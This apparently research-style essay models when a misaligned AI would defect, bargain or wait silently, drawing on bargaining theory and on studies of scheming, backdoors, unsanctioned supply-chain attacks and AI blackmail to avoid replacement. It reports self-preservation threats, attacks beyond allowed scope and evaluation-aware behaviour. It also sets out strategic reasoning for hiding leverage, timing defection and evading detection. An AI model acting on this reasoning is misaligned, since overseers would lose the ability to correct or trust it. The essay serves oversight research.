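The AI still risks losing its opportunity by waiting, but growth now offsets some or all of that risk. With the earlier example values (*c* = 1, *W* = 100, *s* = 0.95), small changes in *g* shift the threshold substantially.

| Expected growth in *p* per period | The AI acts once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| −5% | 0.10 |
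| 0% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 3% | 0.47 |
| 4% | 0.83 |
| 6% | No threshold: it keeps waiting |

At 6 percent growth, *s*(1 + *g*) is 1.007, so the expected value of the opportunity rises by 0.7 percent per period, even after allowing for the risk of shutdown or retraining. The AI also collects its pay while it waits. The break-even growth rate is 1/*s* − 1, or about 5.3 percent in this example. If *s* were 0.99, growth of just over 1 percent would be enough to keep the AI waiting.

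Growth like this can't last, because *p* can't exceed 1. Consider an AI that starts at *p* = 0.10 and grows by 6 percent per period. It passes 0.20 after 12 periods and 0.40 after 24, cooperating throughout. If its expected growth then drops to 1 percent, the threshold becomes 0.25. Its *p* is already far above that, so it defects at once. It may have the same skill and access as it did a period earlier, and defect only because it no longer expects to gain much by waiting.

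A power-driven defection may therefore follow a slowdown in the growth of power, and no fixed level of capability triggers it. The earlier warning about looking only one period ahead matters less when growth is steady or slowing, because an AI that passes the threshold stays past it, so looking further ahead wouldn't change its choice. Looking only one period ahead is still misleading if growth is about to speed up.

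A developer could cause a slowdown through ordinary decisions, such as finishing a model's training, no longer adding permissions, or improving its own defences as fast as the model improves. Precautions can also cause one. Under the rule, an AI at *p* = 0.15 with no growth cooperates. If overseers announce that new restrictions will cut *p* to 0.08 next period, the AI defects, because acting now is worth 15 and waiting is worth only 8.6. If they impose the same restrictions without notice, *p* drops straight to 0.08 and the AI keeps cooperating.

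Permissions and dependence can grow while a model's goals stay the same, but further training may both raise its skill and change its goals. If training adds 6 percent per period to *p* but lowers *s* from 0.95 to 0.90, the threshold is about 0.22, close to its level with no growth. An AI that expects to gain power through retraining therefore has much less reason to wait than one that expects to gain it through wider access.

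### Capability thresholds as alarms

Developers already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stricter handling. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

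Such a threshold helps overseers judge how much damage a defection could do, but it is much less useful for predicting when one will happen. In the example above, an alarm set at *p* = 0.20 would have gone off 12 periods before the defection. After 12 quiet periods, overseers might decide they had set the alarm too low and relax their precautions, which would raise *p* further. The alarm could also fail to go off before a defection, since a skill threshold does not account for leverage the AI has gained through access or dependence.

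An alarm tied to the growth rate would need a score that keeps pace with *p*, but many tests have a ceiling. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra averaged 100 percent success on its individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94 percent for Sol. The next model can't improve on that, so a flat score would reflect the limits of the test. Irregular's longer scenarios leave more room for improvement, since Astra succeeded 59 percent of the time and Sol 27 percent.

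Even a well-measured slowdown wouldn't count as a warning sign, because it would be just as likely with an aligned AI. It does mark a period of higher risk if the AI is misaligned, so overseers could tighten their monitoring just before they freeze a model's permissions or end its training, and keep it tight for some time afterwards.

### When waiting for power makes sense

The growth rule assumes an AI that is already cooperating for strategic reasons. *Scheming AIs* examines whether a model in training would have reason to start doing so, and one of Carlsmith's main questions is whether escape or takeover would be likely enough to succeed. He compares the model to a prisoner whose decision to plan an escape depends partly on the prison's security. A model that expects attempts to fail has less reason to behave well now for a later chance, especially if it has other priorities. It might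 pursue its goal openly early in training, and training might then correct it. Good security could therefore expose some misaligned models sooner, although Carlsmith notes that the correction might instead push a model towards scheming.

He also distinguishes escape from takeover, because escape could be easy and takeover very hard. An AI might have a 0.40 chance of escaping and value freedom at 60, but have only a 0.05 chance of taking over and value that at 100. With *s* at 0.95 and no growth, under the rule it would escape now but not attempt a takeover. Overseers who estimated *p* for takeover alone would think they had plenty of time.

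Carlsmith then asks whether the model's values would survive until it had a chance to defect. Training keeps adjusting a model that already performs well, and those adjustments may change its goals. If only a later model could escape, the values would have to persist through every generation in between, either through the earlier models' influence or by luck. The odds worsen with each period of waiting. At *s* = 0.95, an AI has about a 29 percent chance of lasting 24 periods. Most AIs like the one in the growth example would therefore be gone, or have different goals, before their growth slowed, even though waiting was their best choice given the numbers they had.

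The model must also be patient enough. Carlsmith imagines one that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for escape. How much the model expects to gain also matters. A model at a second-tier developer might foresee a general uprising of AIs but expect many AIs with different values to compete for power afterwards and leave it with little. That smaller expected share lowers *W* in the rule.

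Ambition is the condition that bears most on the growth rule. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that could make 10<sup>70</sup> paperclips after a takeover, or about a dozen in training before its developers caught and modified it. If the model values every paperclip equally, even a tiny chance of takeover justifies scheming, but if it mainly wants one paperclip to exist, it has little to gain from taking over. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI often conclude too quickly that an AI will seek power because power is useful. Many people would accept a billion dollars, for example, but few of them try to build a billion-dollar company.

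For the first model, *c* is negligible in the rule, so the model's level of power hardly matters. It waits while growth exceeds 5.3 percent and defects as soon as growth falls below that, even if *p* is very low. A model with *W* = 10 and no growth would need a *p* of 2, which is impossible, so it never defects. A slowdown in growth is therefore most dangerous with very ambitious AIs, and overseers cannot measure ambition directly.

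Carlsmith thought it far from obvious that several of these conditions would hold. He still estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation. He expected the risk to rise with more powerful models.

### Toy models and planted triggers

Early illustrations of a power-driven turn used very small worlds. *Treacherous Turn* lists two: Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* and Michaël Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*. A gridworld is a board of squares on which a program moves and collects rewards, and Gym is a toolkit for training such programs. In a world this simple, the designer can set the rewards for cooperation and betrayal, and how strong the agent must be to succeed. A toy model can show that the same goal may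 produce good behaviour in a weak agent and betrayal in a strong one, but not how often ordinary training would produce such an agent, because the designer has built in the incentive to turn.

Agents that learn by trial and error have to try betrayal before they can learn when it benefits them. They will probably make failed attempts while they are weak, and these could serve as warning signs. Bostrom's AI doesn't need to make such attempts because it works out its plan by reasoning.

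IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, studied a related problem in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines a trojan as a malicious backdoor deliberately embedded in a model. The trojan stays dormant in normal testing and activates when a specific trigger appears. A model with a trojan resembles an AI that waits silently until it has enough power to defect, except that the trigger, rather than a gain in power, sets off the change in behaviour.

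The programme's teams placed trojans in several kinds of model, including agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Because people planted these triggers, finding them is no evidence that a treacherous turn would arise on its own. The report also describes "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses a model acquires by learning a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass, but these involve no planning or waiting. If small reinforcement-learning agents never developed a treacherous turn on their own, that would be weak evidence against the power explanation, because an agent that doesn't understand its overseers can't estimate its chance of defeating them.

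TrojAI's detection results are more directly relevant. Statistical analysis of a model's parameters worked best on smaller models and was much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but required far more computing power. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept as the trigger. An AI's belief that it has become strong enough to win would be a very abstract trigger.

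### Does misbehaviour that rises with capability support the power explanation?

Even if stronger models misbehave more, power may not be the cause. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to fit the power explanation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models difficult security exercises in a simulation. The instructions specified which systems were in scope, but earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open by accident. The researchers recorded how often a model targeted software projects outside the exercise without being asked.

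Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed supply chain attacks in 29.2 percent of runs for Astra, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the earlier GPT-5.5. But for these figures, Souly and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code, including ones that the project's maintainer blocked.

Skill can raise such a rate by helping a model get further with whatever it tries, and by leading it to try more often because it expects to succeed. Only the second effect is power-driven. Suppose both models were willing to attack in 60 percent of runs, and that Astra got as far as delivery in half of those and Sol in a tenth. The rates would be 30 and 6 percent, very close to the real ones, even though the models were equally willing. A difference in skill like this may explain part of the real gap, because models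 often got stuck at earlier steps until their budget ran out.

A later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence for the second route. The researchers ran the evaluation on eight models and examined the reasoning in runs that stopped short of an attack. GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, held back mainly because they had met or expected practical obstacles. An AI that holds back because it expects to fail behaves much as the rule predicts at low *p*, and the researchers suggest that these models might attack more often where attacking was easier. Sol and Astra, however, mostly said they stopped because the attack would be out of scope or harmful. The obstacles explanation therefore fits the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol better than it fits the larger step from Sol to Astra. The researchers treat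 these classifications as only indicative because many runs mixed several reasons.

The models' apparent motive also counts against the power explanation. The attacks were a way to finish the assigned exercise, so they may not have been defection at all. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely driven to complete tasks, although they say this is hard to establish. In the ten scenarios that had most often drawn out-of-scope behaviour in early tests, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. An automated message told it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated that message as approval in 44 percent of runs. An AI that had been hiding its aims until it was strong enough would be unlikely to ask its overseers for permission.

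Wording also had a large effect. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions in those ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model and its skills were the same in both conditions, so a change in power can't explain the difference. The four remaining attacks are still a concern because the model went ahead despite an explicit limit.

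Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would elsewhere, in which case its attack rate is weak evidence of how it weighs its chances against real overseers. Souly and colleagues think this belief may have contributed to the rise but can't say by how much. Some of the errors Astra claimed to find in the simulation did not exist, so the belief may have been a justification for attacking rather than the cause.

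Another comparison of the same two models found the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a software security company, reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Still, if greater power were enough to make a model exceed its limits, Astra should have done worse on both tests.

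Anthropic's models show no steady rise either. In the evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 4.8 attempted delivery in 8 percent of runs and the more capable Mythos 5 in 60 percent. Three later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1 percent or less. Better training could explain the drop, but so could evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models suspected this much more often.

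Astra and Sol differ in skill, training and perhaps motive, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of power. A better test would change one model's access or resources without changing its training, as some evaluations covered later try to do. Even then, the growth rule doesn't predict that the stronger AI will always misbehave more. An AI at *p* = 0.40 that expects 6 percent growth keeps cooperating, while one at *p* = 0.25 that expects no growth defects. A test that varied current power without controlling for what the model expected to gain later could therefore find no effect, or the opposite effect, even if the power explanation were correct.

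## Demands that grow before any defection

An AI that has become stronger could ask for better terms before it turns on its overseers, much as an employee with a rival job offer might ask for a raise. Overseers could then learn from its requests that its position had improved, while they still had time to respond. Under the decision rule, the AI's *required pay*, the least it must receive each period to keep cooperating, is *pW*(1 − *s*). Required pay increases when *p* rises or *s* falls, but the two changes may make the AI's demands grow in different ways.

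### When an AI would ask first

An AI has reason to make demands only if its overseers can grant something it values, and it helps if the AI can credibly threaten to defect. With the usual illustrative numbers (*W* = 100, *s* = 0.95 and pay of 1 per period), an AI at *p* = 0.15 expects 15 from defecting and 20 from cooperating, so a threat to defect would be a bluff. At *p* = 0.30 it expects 30 from defecting and would carry out the threat, but any pay above 1.5 per period would keep it cooperating.

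The AI will ask for more before defecting only if it also thinks the risk of being punished for asking is low enough. Suppose the AI at *p* = 0.30 asks for 1.6 per period, which is worth 32 over its expected remaining time, while defecting is worth 30. If overseers are certain to agree, asking is better than defecting. If there is a 10 percent chance that they will retrain it instead and leave it with nothing, asking is worth only 28.8, so the AI defects without asking. The break-even risk is just over 6 percent. A bigger demand can justify more risk. If overseers would agree to 3 per period, the AI would ask as long as the risk of retraining was below 50 percent.

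Required pay is a minimum, and the AI may ask for much more. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) describes a simple bargaining model in which one state can seize territory and the other must accept the loss or fight. If the first state knows exactly how much its rival will tolerate losing, it takes that much. An AI that knew how badly its overseers needed it could likewise demand the most they would accept, so the size of a demand may reflect the overseers' weakness more than the AI's chance of defecting successfully.

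### Pay that moves in steps

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) studies how pay should change when a firm and a worker can each break their contract without penalty and trade labour at the going wage, which varies at random. The worker dislikes risk and the firm does not mind it, so both can gain if the firm keeps pay steady. In the best contract that neither side ever wants to break, each level of the going wage has a range of acceptable pay. Pay changes only when it falls outside the current range, and then by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

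Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain why the firm wouldn't raise pay before it had to. Suppose the contract promised a raise next period that the worker did not need in order to stay. The firm could spend less overall by paying slightly more now and slightly less later, because the steadier pay would leave the worker just as well off. So pay rises only when the worker would otherwise leave, and falls only when the firm would otherwise end the contract.

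If an AI's pay followed this pattern, its demands would come in steps. An AI that already received 2 per period would have no credible demand until *p* passed 0.40, so its chance of success could double from 0.20 without any change in its requests. Generous overseers would see fewer demands, so the absence of demands should reassure them less. Pay would also tend to stay high after the AI lost leverage. If *p* rose from 0.20 to 0.40 and then fell back, pay could rise from 1 to 2 and stay there, as long as overseers still preferred the arrangement to ending it.

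In the model, pay stays steady because the worker dislikes risk, but an AI may not share that dislike. In the model, both sides also know everything relevant about their relationship, so the firm can raise pay before the worker has to ask. Overseers can't observe *p*, so they won't know when to offer the AI more. The AI would have to tell them, and they would then have to decide whether it was bluffing.

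### A climb or a jump

If *p* rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.40 while *s* stays at 0.95, required pay climbs from 1 to 1.5 to 2. If *p* instead stays at 0.10 and an announced retirement cuts *s* from 0.95 to 0.80, required pay jumps from 0.5 to 2. A steady climb therefore suggests growing power, and a sudden jump suggests a shorter horizon. Overseers could look for this difference using only the dates and sizes of the AI's demands, without estimating *p* or *s*.

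Other changes can produce the same shapes, however.

| What happens | Required pay, period by period | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| *p* rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.40 | 1, 1.5, 2 | Climb |
| An announced retirement cuts *s* to 0.80, with *p* at 0.10 | 0.5, 2 | Jump |
| New access raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.40 at once | 0.5, 2 | Jump |
| Replacement will follow one of the next ten periods, each equally likely, with *p* at 0.10 | 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5, 10 | Climb |
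| *p* stops growing by 3 percent per period when it reaches 0.40 | 0.9, 2 | Jump |

A large grant of access can look just like a retirement notice, and an uncertain replacement date can look like growing power. The last row follows from the growth rule. When growth stops, the AI's required pay more than doubles, even though the AI is no stronger than before.

Even in the first row, demands rise gradually only if each gain in power surprises the AI. An AI at 0.20 that knew it would reach 0.30 next period would wait without asking for anything in return. It would make demands only after its power had levelled off, so overseers would see one late jump instead of the gradual rise they expected.

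Timing is therefore better evidence than shape. Overseers who log every change in access, computing power and retirement plans can check which of them came just before a demand. A jump in demands the day after a retirement notice, when access hasn't changed for months, suggests a horizon-driven motive. If a developer announces a retirement and grants new permissions in the same week, either could have caused the jump. Leaving a few weeks between such changes would be a minor inconvenience and make any demand easier to interpret.

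### When concessions lead to more demands

Fearon shows that under broad conditions two rational states would both prefer certain settlements to a costly war. They may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep to the settlement. In his account of preventive war, one state knows that its rival will soon be stronger and that nothing can stop the rival from demanding more once it is. If the coming shift in power is large enough compared with the costs of war, the declining state attacks now. It does so to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept, and Fearon stresses that it need not expect the rival ever to attack.

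When an AI is gaining power, its overseers are the declining side, and they may shut it down while its demands are still modest because they can foresee the later ones. An AI that noticed their alarm would lower its estimate of *s*. At *p* = 0.30, a fall in *s* from 0.95 to 0.85 triples its required pay from 1.5 to 4.5. The AI's growing power caused the first demands, but the overseers' reaction has added a horizon problem, and a log of the demands alone would show a climb followed by a jump.

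The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. In one of his models, war destroys a fraction *d* of what the two states are fighting over. If they are patient enough, the declining state will fight when its rival's chance of victory is going to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20 percent of the value, a sudden rise of more than 0.25 is enough.

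The same problem arises when overseers announce restrictions and the AI is the side about to weaken. If the restrictions will cut *p* from 0.40 to 0.10 next period, overseers would have to give the AI 30.5 to keep it cooperative until then, compared with 2 if *p* were steady. They probably couldn't offer that much at once. Promising to give it later would not help much, since they would have little reason to keep the promise after the restrictions took effect. They might see one very large demand just before the defection, or none if the AI saw no point in asking.

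Some concessions would also make the AI stronger. Powell discusses states that bargain over sources of military power, such as strategic territory, where a concession weakens a state's position in later bargaining. He describes Fearon's result that the stronger side makes a series of demands and the other side accepts each one without war, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. A concession that shifts power sharply, such as the loss of a mountain pass, can lead to war.

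Computing power could have this effect for an AI. Suppose an AI at *p* = 0.30 receives 1 per period and needs 1.5. Overseers give it extra computing power, which is worth 0.5 to it but also raises *p* to 0.35. It now needs 1.75, so it asks again. If later concessions have the same proportional effect, the gap between what it needs and what it receives halves each time, and the demands end with the AI receiving 2 per period and *p* at 0.40. If the concessions raised *p* twice as fast, the amount it needs would rise as quickly as the amount it receives, and the gap would never close. Overseers would do better to offer something that gives the AI no new leverage, if it values any such thing.

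### Telling a demand from a request for help

An AI agent would probably make demands in ordinary text during a work session. It might ask for wider permissions, more computing power or a later retirement date, or threaten to disclose or damage something. Most requests for permissions and computing power will be innocent, because agents often can't finish a job without them, and developers want agents to ask before taking a risky step.

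An agent making an ordinary request should drop it when the task is finished or cancelled, and should accept any substitute that gets the job done. If a coding agent asks for permanent administrator access to install one software package, overseers can install the package themselves or grant access that expires in an hour. An agent that still presses for permanent access wants more than the current task requires. But it may just expect to need the access again, so a single case proves little.

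A demand is easiest to recognize when the AI attaches a condition, saying it will do less or do harm unless it gets what it wants. If it states no condition, overseers would have to look for growth in its requests. They should expect more requests from an aligned AI too, because developers give stronger models harder work, which needs more access. Overseers could control for this by repeating a fixed set of tasks and counting what the AI asks for each time. If it asked for more every month to do the same tasks, the increase would be much harder to explain.

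A request to postpone retirement rarely helps with a task, but it doesn't establish that the AI's horizon has changed. A power-driven AI would also value a longer life and might accept it as payment, since an AI at *p* = 0.40 needs pay of 2 when *s* is 0.95 but only 1 when *s* is 0.975. A language model could also ask to keep running because its training text contains many stories of machines that plead for their survival, even if it has no plan to defect.

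### Threats to avoid replacement

*Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), documents an early case of AI models making threats to avoid replacement. In its blackmail scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learned that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible had a damaging secret. Some models threatened to reveal the secret unless he cancelled the replacement.

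The researchers also tested conflicts between the agent's assigned goal and the company's plans. If a model made a threat because it faced replacement, with no conflict over goals, it would be reacting to a shorter future, as the horizon explanation holds. That explanation would not cover a threat made to protect the assigned goal when the model did not face replacement. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists both shutdown threats and goal conflicts among the pressures that elicited misalignment in this and related work, so replacement is probably not the only cause.

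The blackmail fits the jump better than the climb, since the agent made its threat after learning that it would soon be replaced. But the experiment could not have shown a climb, because an agent that appears in a single short scenario has no history of smaller demands to compare with. The agent also discovered the secret that gave it leverage in the same session. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the threat came from a fall in *s* or from a rise in what the agent could achieve by threatening.

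Zhang and colleagues criticise the scenarios as highly synthetic and contrived, and point out that the agent is under immediate time pressure. A model might have treated the scenario as fiction, or blackmailed the executive because it had so few other options. Either would make the results a poor guide to how often deployed agents would make threats.

Newer models differ widely in how often they misbehave. In Zhang and colleagues' own, less urgent scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a misaligned action in 62.1 percent of runs that contained both a threat to the agent and an opportunity to misbehave, compared with 0.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates cover many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, so they don't show how often the models made demands. The low rate for Sonnet 4.6 is encouraging, but training could in principle teach a model to avoid misconduct when it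 recognises a test without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

### Offering a deal before the AI makes a threat

Some researchers want to give misaligned AIs a safe way to ask for what they want. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals will by default be strategic rivals. Each side's best strategy would be to disempower or destroy the other, even if it suffered heavy losses itself. They propose that the law let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and both would lose the gains from future trades if they turned to conflict.

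In the decision rule, such trades raise *c*, and legal protection might also raise *s*. But property rights also carry a risk that Powell's work helps identify, because an AI could use its property to gain leverage. If its wealth raised *p* faster than its trades raised *c*, the rights would bring defection closer.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a narrower deal with AIs that are already conspiring against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Developers would compensate such an AI for helping to make future AIs safe. According to a summary of the paper, AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept, but weaker ones may have no better option. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a similar argument, that an AI with no cooperative option has only the uncooperative one.

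An AI's weakness helps, but much depends on whether it trusts developers. An AI at *p* = 0.10 that receives 1 per period expects 20 from continuing to cooperate. If revealing its aims would end that arrangement, it would need more than 20 to reveal them. If it thought developers were only 10% likely to keep their word, they would have to promise more than 200, which is twice what a successful defection is worth to it.

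An AI would have good reason for such doubts. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans have a lot of control over AIs, which makes it hard for AIs to judge what people tell them. A sincere offer could look the same as a test designed to catch schemers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify in the near term, which would reduce the need for long-term promises. Such deals would matter most to an AI facing retirement, since it may not be around to check whether developers kept a longer promise.

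Developers would also have trouble trusting the AI. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI may be unable to convincingly show that it is misaligned, and suggests paying something for an admission and more for proof. Paying for an admission alone could attract false confessions, including from AIs that are only trying to give the answer developers seem to want. The same discussion proposes using an AI's response to an offer as evidence of whether it was scheming. Acceptance backed by proof would be strong evidence, but a refusal would be weak evidence either way, because an aligned AI has no misalignment to reveal and a schemer that distrusts developers would also refuse.

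### Why a strong AI might not ask

Fearon's work on private information explains why demands can fail even when a party is willing to bargain. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has little reason to believe a claim that a weak state could make just as easily as a strong one. In July 1914, German leaders discounted warnings that Russia would fight, because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. An AI that only announced it was strong enough to defect would face the same disbelief. To convince its overseers, it might have to demonstrate its power, for example by breaking into a system, and that could bring the punishment it was trying to avoid.

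Proving an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise on its demands, but Russia misjudged Japan's strength and refused because it did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. Fearon argues that Japan could not safely correct this belief because explaining how it planned to win might have made victory less likely.

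An AI whose leverage comes from an undiscovered security flaw would be in Japan's position. If it revealed the flaw to support a demand, its overseers could repair it, and *p* might fall from 0.30 to 0.10. Its required pay would then drop from 1.5 to 0.5, so revealing the flaw would remove the basis for the demand. Leverage that overseers already know about is easier to bargain with. If a company can't operate without an AI, the AI loses nothing by saying so. Overseers are therefore more likely to hear demands based on their dependence on the AI than demands based on hidden access or escaped copies.

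Deals can make it less dangerous for an AI to speak up only if the AI believes it can consider them safely. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that an AI might avoid thinking about an offer if overseers could catch it doing so, and proposes giving it a demonstrably private space to reason. A misaligned AI could also use that space to plan a defection unobserved. If developers refuse to provide one, they can still monitor the AI's reasoning, but an AI that expects to be retrained as soon as it admits to different aims has a strong reason to hide them.

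## Defection with no warning at all

Overseers who look for early defections or growing demands may find neither, even when a serious defection is coming. Waiting silently is hard for an AI, though, and researchers disagree about whether real systems could do it.

### What the AI has to get right

An AI will wait silently only if four conditions hold. It must be patient, meaning it cares about succeeding later and expects to last long enough to do so. It must accurately estimate its chance of success *p* and its chance of survival *s*. It must expect punishment for revealing itself, and make no slips.

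Impatience works like a lower survival chance. With the usual illustrative numbers (*c* = 1 and *W* = 100), an AI at *p* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.99 cooperates, because defecting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10.9. If it discounted next period's prospects by a tenth, waiting would be worth only 9.9, so it would defect at once. It would fail nine times out of ten, and most of those failures would warn overseers.

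Poor judgement can have the same result. Suppose an AI's true chance of success is 0.05 but it believes the chance is 0.25. At *s* = 0.95 it defects, and it fails 19 times out of 20. An AI at *p* = 0.10 would also defect too early if it mistook a routine update for its retirement and so put *s* at 0.80.

An AI resists a small temptation only if its expected loss from punishment exceeds the gain. Suppose an AI at *s* = 0.95 could steal something worth 0.5 to it, with a 1 percent chance that overseers would notice and shut it down. If it expects only its ordinary payoff of 1 per period, it has 19 to lose after the current period. Its expected loss from the theft is 0.19, so it steals. An AI that expected a 0.90 chance of takeover two periods from now would have about 82 to lose. Its expected loss would be 0.82, so it would hold back. The AI with the best prospects is therefore the least likely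 to give itself away through petty misconduct.

An AI can let its aims slip without deciding to take a risk. It might mention a plan in written reasoning that it didn't know overseers could read, or give conflicting accounts of the same action. The more conversations it handles, the more chances it has to slip.

### Why both explanations allow it

A power-driven AI waits for a chance to defect, and it can wait a long time if it expects *p* to grow. A horizon-driven AI that is sure to survive until a known end date can also wait, since it has no reason to defect before its last period. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the final round of Affonso's games fits this pattern. Until either AI defected, its record would look the same to overseers as an aligned AI's.

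Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, modelled when a state should use a means of surprise and when it should save it for a more important event. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has found a security flaw it can use only once. Suppose each period brings an opportunity worth anything from 0 to 100 to the AI, with all values equally likely, and the flaw stays open for another period with probability *s*. The AI should use the flaw only if the opportunity is worth more than *t*, the expected value of saving the flaw. At the start of a period, the flaw is worth (10,000 + *t*²)/200 on average, and *t* is *s* times this amount. The threshold *t* is therefore 50 at *s* = 0.80, 72 at *s* = 0.95 and 87 at *s* = 0.99.

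An AI with a secure future would therefore pass up most opportunities to defect, including nearly all the low-stakes ones that overseers might use as tests. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. Overseers could make this mistake after correctly predicting an AI's conduct in thousands of routine tasks, none of which gave it enough reason to exploit the flaw. Axelrod also thought that better observation might increase the potential for surprise. With AI, this could happen if overseers trusted a new monitoring system enough to grant access they would otherwise have withheld.

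### What a clean record is worth

Suppose overseers think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is misaligned. They then make 1,000 observations and see nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is misaligned is now

0.1 × *L* / (0.1 × *L* + 0.9)

where *L* is the probability that a misaligned AI would produce 1,000 clean observations. The formula assumes that an aligned AI always produces a clean record and that each observation is a separate chance to slip.

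| How often a misaligned AI slips | *L* | Probability of misalignment after 1,000 clean observations |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 10% |
| Once in 10,000 observations | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| Once in 1,000 observations | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| Once in 100 observations | 0.00004 | Below 0.001% |

If a misaligned AI never slips, neither the 1,000 observations nor a million more would change the probability. If it slips once in 1,000 observations on average, the probability falls to about 3.9 percent. Only slips that overseers notice count, so if they catch one in ten, the probability falls only to 9.1 percent.

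Overseers won't know which row of the table applies. Suppose they think half of misaligned AIs never slip and the other half slip once in 1,000 observations. After 1,000 clean observations, the probability that the AI is misaligned is 7.1 percent, and further clean observations can't bring it below about 5.3 percent. A clean record can rule out only the AIs that slip, so overseers need evidence other than good behaviour to go lower.

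The result also depends on the starting estimate. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a chance of about 25 percent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming. From there, the same 1,000 clean observations would leave the estimate at 25 percent if a schemer never slips, and lower it to about 11 percent if a schemer slips once in 1,000 observations on average.

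### Would the first attempt succeed?

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI strikes only once it is strong enough to win, so its overseers never see a failed attempt. This doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An AI needs to be able to defeat its overseers, deceive them, and judge whether it could win yet. If it learns to deceive and to judge its chances before it can defeat them, its first attempt will probably succeed even if progress is gradual, because it will wait until it can win. Sailors planning a mutiny may likewise keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined.

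Those who expect early failures deny at least one of the four conditions. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that AI will be patient. A model near human level may know that its developers will discard it after testing and that its successors probably won't share its goal. If it values success enough, it has reason to defect even at poor odds. The post argues that developers can make shared goals very unlikely by changing the structure and random starting point of each new model. It allows an exception if development is so fast that models go from far below human ability to far above it with little in between.

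*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats waiting as a trade-off between a higher chance of success and the risk that training will change the AI's goal in the meantime. On this view, the AI should act when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the gain. To see how much this matters under the decision rule, suppose *p* starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.02 per period until it levels off at 0.90, with *c* and *W* as before.

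| Survival chance *s* | *p* when the AI acts | Attempts per 100 misaligned AIs | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 45 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 28 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 35 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 64 | 55 |

The rest of each hundred lose their chance before they act. Nine attempts succeed for each one that fails at *s* = 0.98, but at *s* = 0.80 six fail for each success. All of these AIs judge their position perfectly, so short lives alone can produce failed attempts. The table treats each AI separately, although a single successful takeover might prevent overseers from learning from later failures.

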